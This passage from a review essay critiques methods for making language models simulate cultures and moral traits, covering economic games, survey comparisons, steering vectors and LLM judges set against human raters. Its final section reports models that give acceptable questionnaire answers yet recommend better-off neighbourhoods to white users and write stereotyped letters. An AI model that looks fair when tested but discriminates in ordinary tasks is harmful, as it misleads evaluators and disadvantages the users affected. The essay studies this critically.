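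In the dictator game, agents across all six societies agreed to only 178 of 6,600 proposed splits, or fewer than 3 per cent. No agent agreed to an equal split more than 4 times in 100. These answers don't reveal an interpretable preference, because the agents nearly always refused, whether the proposal was to give nothing, half or everything. The wording may be to blame, since each agent had to say whether it accepted an experimenter's proposal to give "at most" a certain amount. An agent could refuse because the amount was too high or too low, or because it objected to an experimenter deciding.

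These refusals undermine the claim that no agent was purely selfish. A selfish dictator would agree to give nothing. The agents mostly declined to do so, but they mostly declined every other split too, and five of the six accepted giving nothing more often than any other split. The paper describes the Yanomami agent as closest to the self-interested player of economic theory, yet it accepted only four splits in 1,100 and agreed to keep all the money only once in 100 times. The ultimatum game is better evidence against pure selfishness, because agents often turned down money that a selfish responder would have taken.

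The finding that the Machiguenga and Tsimane agents were more self-interested than the Aché agent also depends on the dictator game. In that game, the Machiguenga agent agreed to give nothing 20 times in 100 and the Tsimane agent 21 times, compared with 3 times for the Aché agent. This fits anthropologists' description of the Machiguenga and Tsimane as cooperating mainly within the family. But the Machiguenga agent was the most willing to make generous offers in the ultimatum game, so the pattern doesn't hold across games.

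The human benchmark may also contain an error. González Bonorino and colleagues list the Orma's ultimatum offers as averaging 31 per cent and their dictator gifts as 40 to 50 per cent. Henrich and colleagues report roughly the reverse, so the newer paper seems to have swapped the two games.

### Ideals from an encyclopedia

When the Hadza agent refused $6 out of $10, it explained that taking more than the proposer would go against Hadza egalitarianism. A reader of an encyclopedia entry on the Hadza might well expect that, but the fieldworkers described sharing that was often grudging. González Bonorino and colleagues acknowledge that their profiles draw mostly on articles by WEIRD writers, with Wikipedia and *National Geographic* among the common sources. They suggest using songs and stories that ethnographers have collected from the people themselves.

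A profile full of ideals is a poor guide to what people do with money, but it could suit a trait dataset better, because the dataset needs people's idea of altruism rather than their behaviour. The games don't test this. A more relevant test would be to ask the agents what generosity means and compare their answers with interviews like those Townsend conducted among the Ik.

Published field results might also have reached the agents through GPT-3.5's training data or the web search. In their revision of *LLMs Can Model Non-WEIRD Populations* for the 2026 meeting of the American Economic Association, González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja conceded that their test was "in-sample" for this reason and could not show that the method works for new groups. They say that a rigorous test would profile an unstudied society and run the agents before the fieldwork. This problem weakens the matches more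 than the mismatches. If the Hadza agent refused low offers because it drew on published reports of Hadza refusals, the match is not evidence that the method works for unstudied peoples. But the Machiguenga agent plainly wasn't copying the published average of 26 per cent.

Each agent also represents an average member of its population, and the revised paper states that it does not model variation within a population. The 100 repetitions capture randomness in how GPT-3.5 picks its words, not disagreement among villagers. Most of the variation in real players' offers was within groups, so simulating only an average member leaves most of it out.

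GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, and a current model might follow the profiles better. The team saw no significant gains in reasoning or coherence with GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus, but those models are old too. A larger model also wouldn't fix a profile that omits how people actually share, or a question that agents of every society refuse.

### One idea of altruism, turned up or down

Two of the three researchers have since tried a different method rather than rerunning the games. In *Synthetic Cultural Agents from Aggregate Anchors*, Gonzalez-Bonorino, Biriukova and Capra (2026) built models for sixteen countries without using written profiles. They started from the Global Preferences Survey, which measures six traits across countries, including altruism, trust and *positive reciprocity*, the inclination to return favours. For each trait, they recorded only whether a country was above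 or below the world average.

Language models then wrote 658 scenarios, each with two responses, one meant to show more of a trait and the other less. In one scenario, a fellow student who once tutored you for free needs help with a project. The team trained each country's version of Llama 3.1 8B to prefer the response meant to show more of the trait if the country was above average on it, and the other response if the country was below average.

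This method gives every country the same conception of altruism. The United States is above average on all six traits and Mexico is below average on all six, so the Mexican training data is the American data with every preference reversed. Russia is also below average on all six, so its preferences are the same as Mexico's. Gonzalez-Bonorino and colleagues acknowledge that the generator judged which response showed more of a trait, and that no experiment verified its judgments. A model trained this way could learn that Mexicans are less altruistic than Americans, but not that they mean something different by altruism.

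The team tested the models on questions from the World Values Survey without naming the country. For trust, the models' scores perfectly separated the above-average countries from the rest. For altruism, their scores had a correlation of only 0.29 with the Global Preferences Survey. But the altruism questions were about membership of charities, environmental groups and self-help groups, and real people's answers to them were almost unrelated to the Global Preferences Survey's altruism scores across 42 countries (a correlation of 0.03). The models' low correlation therefore doesn't show that they had failed to learn about altruism.

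Telling the untrained model to answer as a typical adult in a named country did no better. Its altruism scores had a correlation of −0.23 with the survey, with a margin of error that included zero. Naming the country did bring the spread of answers closer to that of real people. To match people's answers, about 46 per cent of the model's probability would have had to move to other answers when the prompt named no country, compared with 37 per cent when it named one. The runs were not fully comparable, but they suggest that a model can answer more like people in general without getting the differences between countries right.

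In the survey data behind this study, altruism and positive reciprocity fall on the same side of the world average in 15 of the 16 countries, with Great Britain the only exception. National averages are weak evidence about individuals, and the team chose the countries to cover a range of profiles. Still, the pattern is hard to reconcile with Sun and Zhang's dataset, which treats returning favours as the opposite of altruism.

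### Changing the language

Asking a model a question in Hindi might bring out Hindi speakers' moral views without any description of them, because the model learned the language largely from text they wrote. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish in *One Model, Many Morals*, a paper they later revised with newer models. They used 13 open-weight models from the Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families, ranging from 2 to 70 billion parameters.

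The most informative of their four datasets has moral judgments that people gave in each of the six languages, so the right answer in Hindi is what most Hindi-speaking participants said. A score of 1 means perfect agreement with the majority:

| Language | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

The models gave different verdicts in different languages, but using a language didn't make their verdicts match those of its speakers. On another dataset, whose correct answers came from Chinese annotators, the models scored slightly higher in Russian than in Chinese.

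A low score could mean that a model has foreign values or that it understands the language badly. The Hindi score suggests poor understanding. A model that gave the same verdict every time would score about 0.33 if the right answers were split evenly between two options, so the Hindi answers may reflect little moral judgment.

Farid and colleagues also found that the reasoning behind the verdicts varied much less. Utilitarian reasoning, which judges an act by its consequences, was the most common in every language except Hindi, where reasoning from duty was. They conclude that changing the language changes a model's judgments without giving it a local way of reasoning.

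This conclusion rests on narrower evidence than the finding about verdicts, which covered all 13 models. The analysis of reasoning covered only Qwen3.5-27B, and Llama 3.3 70B classified the explanations. One expert checked 40 explanations in English and Hindi and mostly agreed with Llama, but the other four languages went unchecked. If the result holds more widely, a generator asked for an Arabic rubric might write fluent Arabic and still score answers by their consequences.

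### Fitting rich Western countries best

Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) covered far more languages with a single model in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*. They gave GPT-4o-mini 13 questions from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, in the exact wording interviewers had used in each country. Each question asks how justifiable something is, such as divorce or cheating on taxes, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). They asked each question ten times per language, then weighted the languages by their share of each country's interviews.

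GPT-4o-mini's answers varied by language, but they matched public opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries. The gap between WEIRD countries and the rest of the world was also smaller in the model's answers than in the surveys. This was mostly due to personal matters such as abortion, divorce and homosexuality, where answers in every language clustered near WEIRD levels. On bribery and tax evasion, the model's answers condemned nearly everything everywhere. The exception was political violence, where the model's answers varied more between countries than people's did.

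The paper is inconsistent about how the model compares with people outside the WEIRD countries. It describes the model as more restrictive than local people on personal matters, but also says that the model's answers cluster at the levels of WEIRD countries, which are more accepting on these matters. If the second claim is right, the model should be more permissive than people elsewhere.

Prompting in a language also can't distinguish between countries that share it. Interviewers used only Spanish in twelve of the places surveyed, including Mexico, Argentina and Bolivia, and the prompts didn't name the country. The method therefore assigns all twelve the same views on any question asked in all of them, even if GPT-4o-mini knows how they differ. Small-scale societies pose a different problem, because many have left little text in their own languages for a model to learn from.

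Results for GPT-4o-mini may not hold for other models. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (Aksoy, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 and Mistral NeMo with a questionnaire on moral foundations in eight languages. Some models adapted to the language, while others showed biases that Aksoy attributes to their training data.

### Naming the country

A team at Utrecht University published two comparisons in 2025 that kept the prompts in English and named a country instead. Both used the World Values Survey and a 2013 Pew Research Center survey, but they reached different conclusions. For most models, the team compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two sentences in pairs such as "In Egypt, divorce is right" and "In Egypt, divorce is wrong".

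In the more optimistic paper, Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, correlated the scores of 20 models with the surveys:

| Correlation with the two surveys | Models |
|---|---|
| Clearly positive on both (0.39 to 0.68) | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemma 9B, Falcon 40B Instruct |
| Weakly positive on both (0.15 to 0.21) | GPT-2 base, Llama 3 8B |
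| Mixed, near zero or missing on one | GPT-2 Medium and Large, OPT-125M, BLOOMZ, BLOOM 176B, Qwen 0.5B and 72B, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, GPT-NeoX 20B, Dolly 12B |
| Negative on both (−0.16 to −0.60) | OPT-350M, Llama 2 70B, Falcon3 7B |

They conclude that larger models and those trained to follow instructions often reflect moral attitudes better, though size alone doesn't guarantee this. OpenAI's chat models had an easier task, because they rated each behaviour directly on a numerical scale. But Gemma and Falcon 40B also did well on the sentence comparison, so the difference in method can't explain all the good results.

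The other paper, *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025), tested only small, old models: GPT-2 Medium and Large, OPT-125M, BLOOM 560M and Qwen 0.5B. For each topic, the team measured how much the scores varied between countries. Countries looked much more alike in the models' scores than in the surveys, and no model reliably identified the topics on which countries disagree most. Homosexuality was the second most divisive topic in both surveys, but BLOOM and Qwen ranked it as one of the least divisive. The team found no convincing benefit from size or multilingual training, although the largest model they tested has fewer than a billion parameters.

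The choice of models explains part of the disagreement, but the two papers also measure different things. The first paper's correlations pool every country and topic. A model could get a high correlation by predicting that people nearly everywhere condemn theft more than divorce, even if it couldn't predict how Egypt differs from Sweden. The second paper's measure isolates the differences between countries, which a researcher would want a culturally specific generator to capture. Applying that measure to GPT-4o and newer models would show whether they have improved in this respect.

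Both papers also score a refusal to answer a World Values Survey question as 0 on a scale that starts at 1. This makes countries where many people declined to answer look stricter, so some of the apparent differences between countries may come from how refusals were scored.

None of the moral questions in these survey comparisons is about giving or helping. They cover topics such as bribery, abortion and gambling, and mostly concern what people may do rather than what they owe each other. A generator could match Egyptian opinion on all of them and still write "fair exchange" into the instructions for selfishness when asked for an Egyptian altruism dataset.

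## Replacing the generator and asking human raters

Researchers can check a trait dataset by replacing one of the models that helped make it, or by comparing the models' scores with people's. Feng and colleagues did both in their PERSONA study, which built vectors for ten personality traits, one for each end of each Big Five dimension. Two of these traits, *compassionate* and *self-interested*, are the ends of agreeableness and come closest to altruism and its opposite. In the main study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the generator and GPT-4.1-mini the judge.

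### Smaller generators, slightly lower scores

To check whether the method depends on Claude, Feng and colleagues had three smaller Qwen models write the contrasting instructions instead. They used the new vectors to steer Llama-3-8B and tested it on PersonalityBench, an outside benchmark with about 90 questions for each dimension. GPT-4o rated how strongly each answer showed the intended trait, from 1 to 5. Each dimension's score is the sum of the average ratings for its two ends, so the maximum is 10.

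| Model that wrote the instructions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.28 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.05 |
| Qwen2.5-1B | 8.93 |

The method works even with a weak generator. With the smallest Qwen model as the generator, it still beat a prompt that describes the desired personality in a single adjective (8.39) and an older steering technique (8.20).

But the four generators could have different conceptions of a trait and still get similar scores. Suppose Claude wrote instructions for compassion that put family first, while Qwen wrote instructions to treat strangers like family. On a question about a colleague who had just had bad news, both vectors would make Llama answer kindly, and GPT-4o would probably rate both answers close to 5. The difference would appear only on questions where family and strangers compete for help.

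A single adjective in the prompt is also enough to score well on agreeableness. The one-adjective prompt, which doesn't describe the trait, scored 9.72, slightly higher than the 9.69 for the vectors based on Claude's instructions.

Feng and colleagues report only each generator's average over the five dimensions, which was 0.32 lower for Qwen2.5-7B than for Claude. That difference could come from a small drop in every dimension or from a 1.6-point drop in agreeableness alone, from 9.69 to 8.09.

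The replacement was also only partial. Feng and colleagues mention changing only the model that wrote the instructions, so the questions and rubrics presumably still came from Claude. All four generators presumably worked from the same trait descriptions, which the researchers supplied. If those descriptions present a self-interested person as sceptical and direct, all four could easily write bluntness into their instructions.

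A more direct test was within reach. Feng and colleagues had already compared their ten trait vectors with one another by *cosine similarity*:

cos(*v*, *w*) = (*v* · *w*) / (|*v*| |*w*|)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The vectors for *calm* and *dependable* scored 0.75. The same calculation could compare the *compassionate* vector from Claude's instructions with the one from Qwen's. A low similarity would suggest that the two sets of instructions had elicited different traits. A high similarity would be harder to interpret, because the same target model writes the answers in both cases and its own associations with the trait affect both vectors.

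### One rubric, three judges

On the held-back questions, Feng and colleagues then had Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro score the same answers as GPT-4.1-mini. Across ten traits and four steering strengths, the three judges' average scores never differed by more than 3.4 points out of 100. These are their scores for self-interest:

| Steering | GPT-4.1-mini | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
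|---|---|---|---|
| Away from self-interest (−1) | 4.8 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| None (0) | 7.7 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| Towards self-interest (+1) | 12.6 | 13.0 | 12.2 |
| Strongly towards self-interest (+2) | 20.8 | 21.1 | 20.5 |

Feng and colleagues write that self-interest scored between 4.5 and 8.0 at every steering strength and with every judge, but the scores in their own table go up to 21.1. The range fits only the first two rows, where the model wasn't steered towards self-interest. The model did resist the trait, but less completely than they suggest.

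Two judges can have close average scores and still disagree about individual answers. If one scored two answers 0 and 40 and the other scored both 20, each would average 20.

All three judges also worked from the same rubric, which included a definition written by the generator. It said that being *consistent* "involves preferring traditional and conventional approaches". An artist who breaks with tradition in every painting is consistent in everyday English, but not under this definition. Because the judges were given the definition, their agreement can't show that they would have defined the trait in the same way themselves.

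### Three experts and 200 answers

Feng and colleagues were aware of the danger of circularity, so they also used human raters. GPT-4o had turned items from a standard Big Five questionnaire into everyday scenarios. For each of the ten traits, the steered model answered five of these scenarios at four steering strengths, giving 200 answers in total. Three experts rated every answer from 1 to 5 without seeing the steering strength or one another's ratings. GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same answers using the same rubric.

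Each model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.91 with the experts' mean rating, and neither model's correlation fell below 0.87 on any trait. The average ratings were also close, at 3.28 for each model and 3.29 for the experts.

This is good evidence that the models apply the rubric much as these experts do, but it doesn't test whether the rubric defines the trait correctly. If a rubric for altruism gave top marks to anyone who refuses to be thanked, people and models could agree perfectly on the scores and still be measuring modesty rather than altruism.

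The experts used a 1-to-5 rubric that gives only each trait's name and its place in the Big Five. A rater learns that *self-interested* means low agreeableness and has to decide what else it means. The experts didn't use the 0-to-100 rubrics that Claude wrote for building the vectors, which define each trait. They weren't asked whether Claude's definitions were any good, and unlike the philosophers who wrote the MoReBench rubrics, they had no say in the criteria.

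The raters had to rely on their own idea of each trait, so it matters who they were. Feng and colleagues describe them as PhDs in AI and sociology with expertise in personality psychology. Specialists who have studied the same theory of personality probably share its idea of agreeableness, and models were trained on the same textbooks. A market trader who bargains hard all day and feeds a dozen relatives every evening might not put competitiveness and selfishness at the same end of a scale.

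GPT-4.1-mini's ratings show that the choice of rubric and questions can change which trait scores higher. Averaged over the four steering strengths, the model gave careless answers 46 out of 100 on Claude's rubric and self-interested answers only 11. On the 1-to-5 rubric, it gave 2.15 for carelessness and 2.35 for self-interest, and the experts' averages were similar (2.22 and 2.38). The questions differed as well as the rubrics, and five scenarios per trait is a small sample, so it isn't clear which change was responsible. Still, a reader who saw only the first set of scores would conclude that self-interest is far harder to induce than carelessness, which the second set doesn't support.

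Steering probably also made high correlations easier to get. A model steered strongly towards carelessness answers very differently from one steered away from it, so almost any rater would rank their answers the same way, as with the clear-cut pairs in Moskvoretskii and colleagues' check on evil.

### The same order, different scores

A correlation measures whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together, not whether they are equal. Suppose people rate three answers 2, 3 and 4 for altruism, and a model rates them 4, 4.5 and 5. The correlation is:

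*r* = Σ (*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*) / √[Σ (*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)² Σ (*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*)²]

Here *x*ᵢ and *y*ᵢ are the two ratings of answer *i*, and *x̄* and *ȳ* are the averages, 3 and 4.5. People's ratings differ from their average by −1, 0 and 1, and the model's by −0.5, 0 and 0.5. The top and bottom of the fraction are both 1, so the correlation is a perfect 1. Yet the model's ratings are too high by 2, 1.5 and 1 points, or 1.5 on average.

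This makes no difference to researchers who only want to know which answer is the most altruistic, but it matters for a filter like Sun and Zhang's. With a cut-off of 3 in this example, the model would accept all three answers as altruistic, including one that people rate below 3.

Researchers studying moral judgment have run into the same problem. In 2023, Danica Dillion and others found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings and people's across 464 moral scenarios. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), which describes this much-cited result, is sceptical of using models in place of human participants.

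Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study in *Scientific Reports* by Matthew Grizzard and colleagues. They compared the predictions of two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, with the average ratings of 940 people for 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. The models' ratings correlated highly with people's but clearly differed from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral actions too favourably and bad actions too harshly.

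If a judge with the same habits filtered a trait dataset, exaggerating both ends of the scale would do little harm when the cut-off is in the middle, because answers would stay on the same side of it. Rating neutral actions too highly would be worse, because it could push doubtful answers over the cut-off.

Grizzard and colleagues also found that one model used only 9 different scores for the 60 situations and the other used 16, while the average human ratings took 57 different values. The comparison is a little unfair because averaging over many people produces values such as 2.37 that no single person would choose, and one person rating 60 situations might also use only a handful of numbers. Repeated scores are still a practical problem in a judge, because when two answers get the same score, the scores don't show which is more altruistic.

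Whether 52 clear differences out of 60 are alarming depends on their size. In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 727 people, representative of the United States in age, gender and ethnicity, rate 144 scenarios from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral). They split the ratings at random into two halves 1,000 times and compared the halves' averages. The gap averaged 0.23 points and was statistically significant every time. A significant gap between a model and people may therefore be no more meaningful than a gap between two groups of Americans.

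But the models' errors were larger than that. Dillion and colleagues report a mean squared error (the average squared difference between a model's rating and people's average rating) of 0.57 for Qwen-3-32B and 1.00 for GPT-5. The square roots give typical errors of about 0.75 and 1 point, roughly three to four times the human yardstick, though the two measures aren't strictly comparable.

The models also rank differently by squared error than by correlation. GPT-5 had the highest correlation of the four models tested, at 0.97, but its squared error was nearly twice Qwen's. The same happened in a second test, on 36 survey questions about family and gender roles in 32 countries. GPT-4.1 had a higher correlation with national averages than Llama 3.3 70B (0.60 compared with 0.50) but also a larger squared error (0.43 compared with 0.34). A team that picked its judge by correlation would therefore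 choose GPT-5 in the first test and GPT-4.1 in the second, even though Qwen and Llama gave more accurate scores.

The correlations were much lower for the survey than for the moral scenarios, which is a reason for caution about relying on American raters. The topics also differed, so nationality may not be the only cause. GPT-4.1 matched the United States, Italy and Hungary relatively well but did badly on Denmark, France and Japan, while Llama did best on India and South Africa, so the errors don't divide simply between Western and non-Western countries.

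Dillion and colleagues found that models predicted human disagreement fairly well, although they were bad at predicting when their own ratings were wrong. Asking a model directly for the spread of human ratings worked better than asking it the same question 500 times, which gave a poor estimate of how much people disagree. A team with money for only 50 human-rated dilemmas could ask a model which ones are likely to divide people and have those rated.

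Raters can also report when a dilemma makes no sense. Dillion and colleagues criticise an earlier test by Schröder and colleagues for including scenarios like one where someone "rescued a tree from an injured kitten". If people and a model disagree about that scenario, the question is probably to blame. A generator that writes hundreds of dilemmas will write some bad ones, and low agreement on those is not evidence about anyone's idea of altruism.

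### From a value to a rule

In *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025) had people assess the reasoning that leads from an abstract value to a rule for a particular case. This step comes before the finished answers that Feng and colleagues' experts rated.

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini wrote moral scenarios modelled on four existing dilemmas, along with possible actions and their consequences. For each scenario, the models took a value from moral foundations theory, derived a rule from it, and wrote one argument that an action satisfied the rule and another that it broke the rule. In one scenario, a doctor called Lucas learns that a terminally ill patient wants help to die. The model derived the rule that one should uphold the sanctity of life from the value of sanctity, and wrote an argument that Lucas would break this rule by helping.

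The annotators came from a pool of eight people, all at the level of graduate students or above. They had two tasks:

- rate how convincingly the rule follows from the value, from 1 to 4, or mark the value as irrelevant to the scenario;
- decide whether the argument about the action is correct or incorrect.

Galatolo and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with Krippendorff's alpha:

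α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance, so an alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On samples of more than 200 items per task, alpha was 0.68 for the first and 0.70 for the second. The annotators disagreed a little less than a third as much as chance would predict.

Having the model argue both sides was a sensible precaution, because an annotator who approved everything that sounded plausible would soon approve contradictory arguments. But annotators can agree with the model's reasoning without sharing its values. An annotator who believes that dying patients should be free to choose can still mark the argument about Lucas as correct, since helping the patient die does break that rule. The list of values was also fixed before the annotators started, so they could reject a value as irrelevant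 to a scenario but couldn't add one that the model had missed.

The first task is nevertheless closer to a test of a definition than anything in the PERSONA study. A team could start from the value of generosity, let a model derive the rule "give without expecting anything back", and ask people how convincing the step is. The result would depend heavily on the choice of annotators, because eight people with graduate-level education might all rate the rule highly, while an Ik villager who thinks of generosity as giving to someone in need might give it a low rating.

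Galatolo and colleagues also asked 18 open models to do the annotators' job after seeing five examples. The models ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and are no longer new. The best one matched the human verdict on 71 per cent of the arguments about actions, but on only 42 per cent of the derivations from values. Part of the difference comes from the number of options, because a random guess is right about half the time on the first task, which has two options, and a fifth of the time on the second, which has five. But the human annotators agreed with one another almost equally well on both tasks, so the models seem to have had particular trouble judging whether a rule captures a value. That weakness is worrying in a judge of altruism, and a correlation based on easy answers could hide it.

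### Questionnaires and conduct

Another way to check a score is to see whether it predicts what a model does. Jung and colleagues gave 17 models three questionnaires that psychologists use with people and compared the results with the models' behaviour on related tasks.

| Trait | Questionnaire | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Sexism | 22 statements about women and men | Reference letters for 24 women and 24 men |
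| Racism | 8 questions about Black Americans | Neighbourhoods recommended to Black and white people in ten US cities |
| Morality | 30 items on the five moral foundations | Advice on 227 dilemmas |

The questionnaires passed one standard test of construct validity, which is whether related traits correlate. Models that scored higher for sexism also tended to score higher for racism (a correlation of 0.47), as people do. Two other patterns from human studies also appeared. On this evidence alone, a researcher would have concluded that the questionnaires work for models.

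The scores failed to predict behaviour. For every trait, the correlation between score and behaviour was either weakly positive or negative. For sexism and racism, the models that behaved worst tended to get the best scores. Sun and Zhang's steered model showed a similar mismatch, sounding more forgiving while punishing more.

Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt questions about women or Black people trigger a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter doesn't. This is plausible, but model size may also explain part of the racism result. The team used an index of income, rent, unemployment and similar figures to measure how much better-off the neighbourhoods recommended to white users were. In the Qwen 2.5 family, this gap grew steadily with model size, from 0.86 for the 7B model to 3.21 for the 72B model. It was almost zero for Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model. A model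 can't steer white users towards prosperous neighbourhoods unless it can identify them, so some of the small models may have looked fair because they couldn't. If larger models are also better at recognising which questionnaire answers are acceptable, that would produce a negative correlation between the two measures.

A more basic problem is that the measure of sexism counts some pronouns as stereotyped words. Jung and colleagues counted stereotyped words in the letters, including "communal" words such as *kind*, *caring* and *help*. Their published list of communal words also contains *her* and *him*, but not *his*, so "Her research impressed me" contains a communal word and "His research impressed me" does not. A model could therefore appear to describe women as more communal even if its letters for women and men differed only in their pronouns. This flaw may partly explain the weak link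 between questionnaire and behaviour.

The models behaved too similarly on morality for the comparison to reveal much. Each model's advice upheld fairness in between 59 and 71 per cent of dilemmas, and repeated runs of a single model could vary by several points. The ranking of the models is therefore partly chance, and no questionnaire could predict it well.

The advice was open-ended, so GPT-4o judged whether it recommended a given action. Two of the researchers labelled 100 answers by hand, and GPT-4o agreed with them on 88. Most of the mismatches came from ambiguous advice. As in the PERSONA study, people checked only how well a model had applied a label. They could confirm that a model had advised confronting the friend who refuses to shower, but they didn't check whether the dataset was right to label confronting her as upholding purity.
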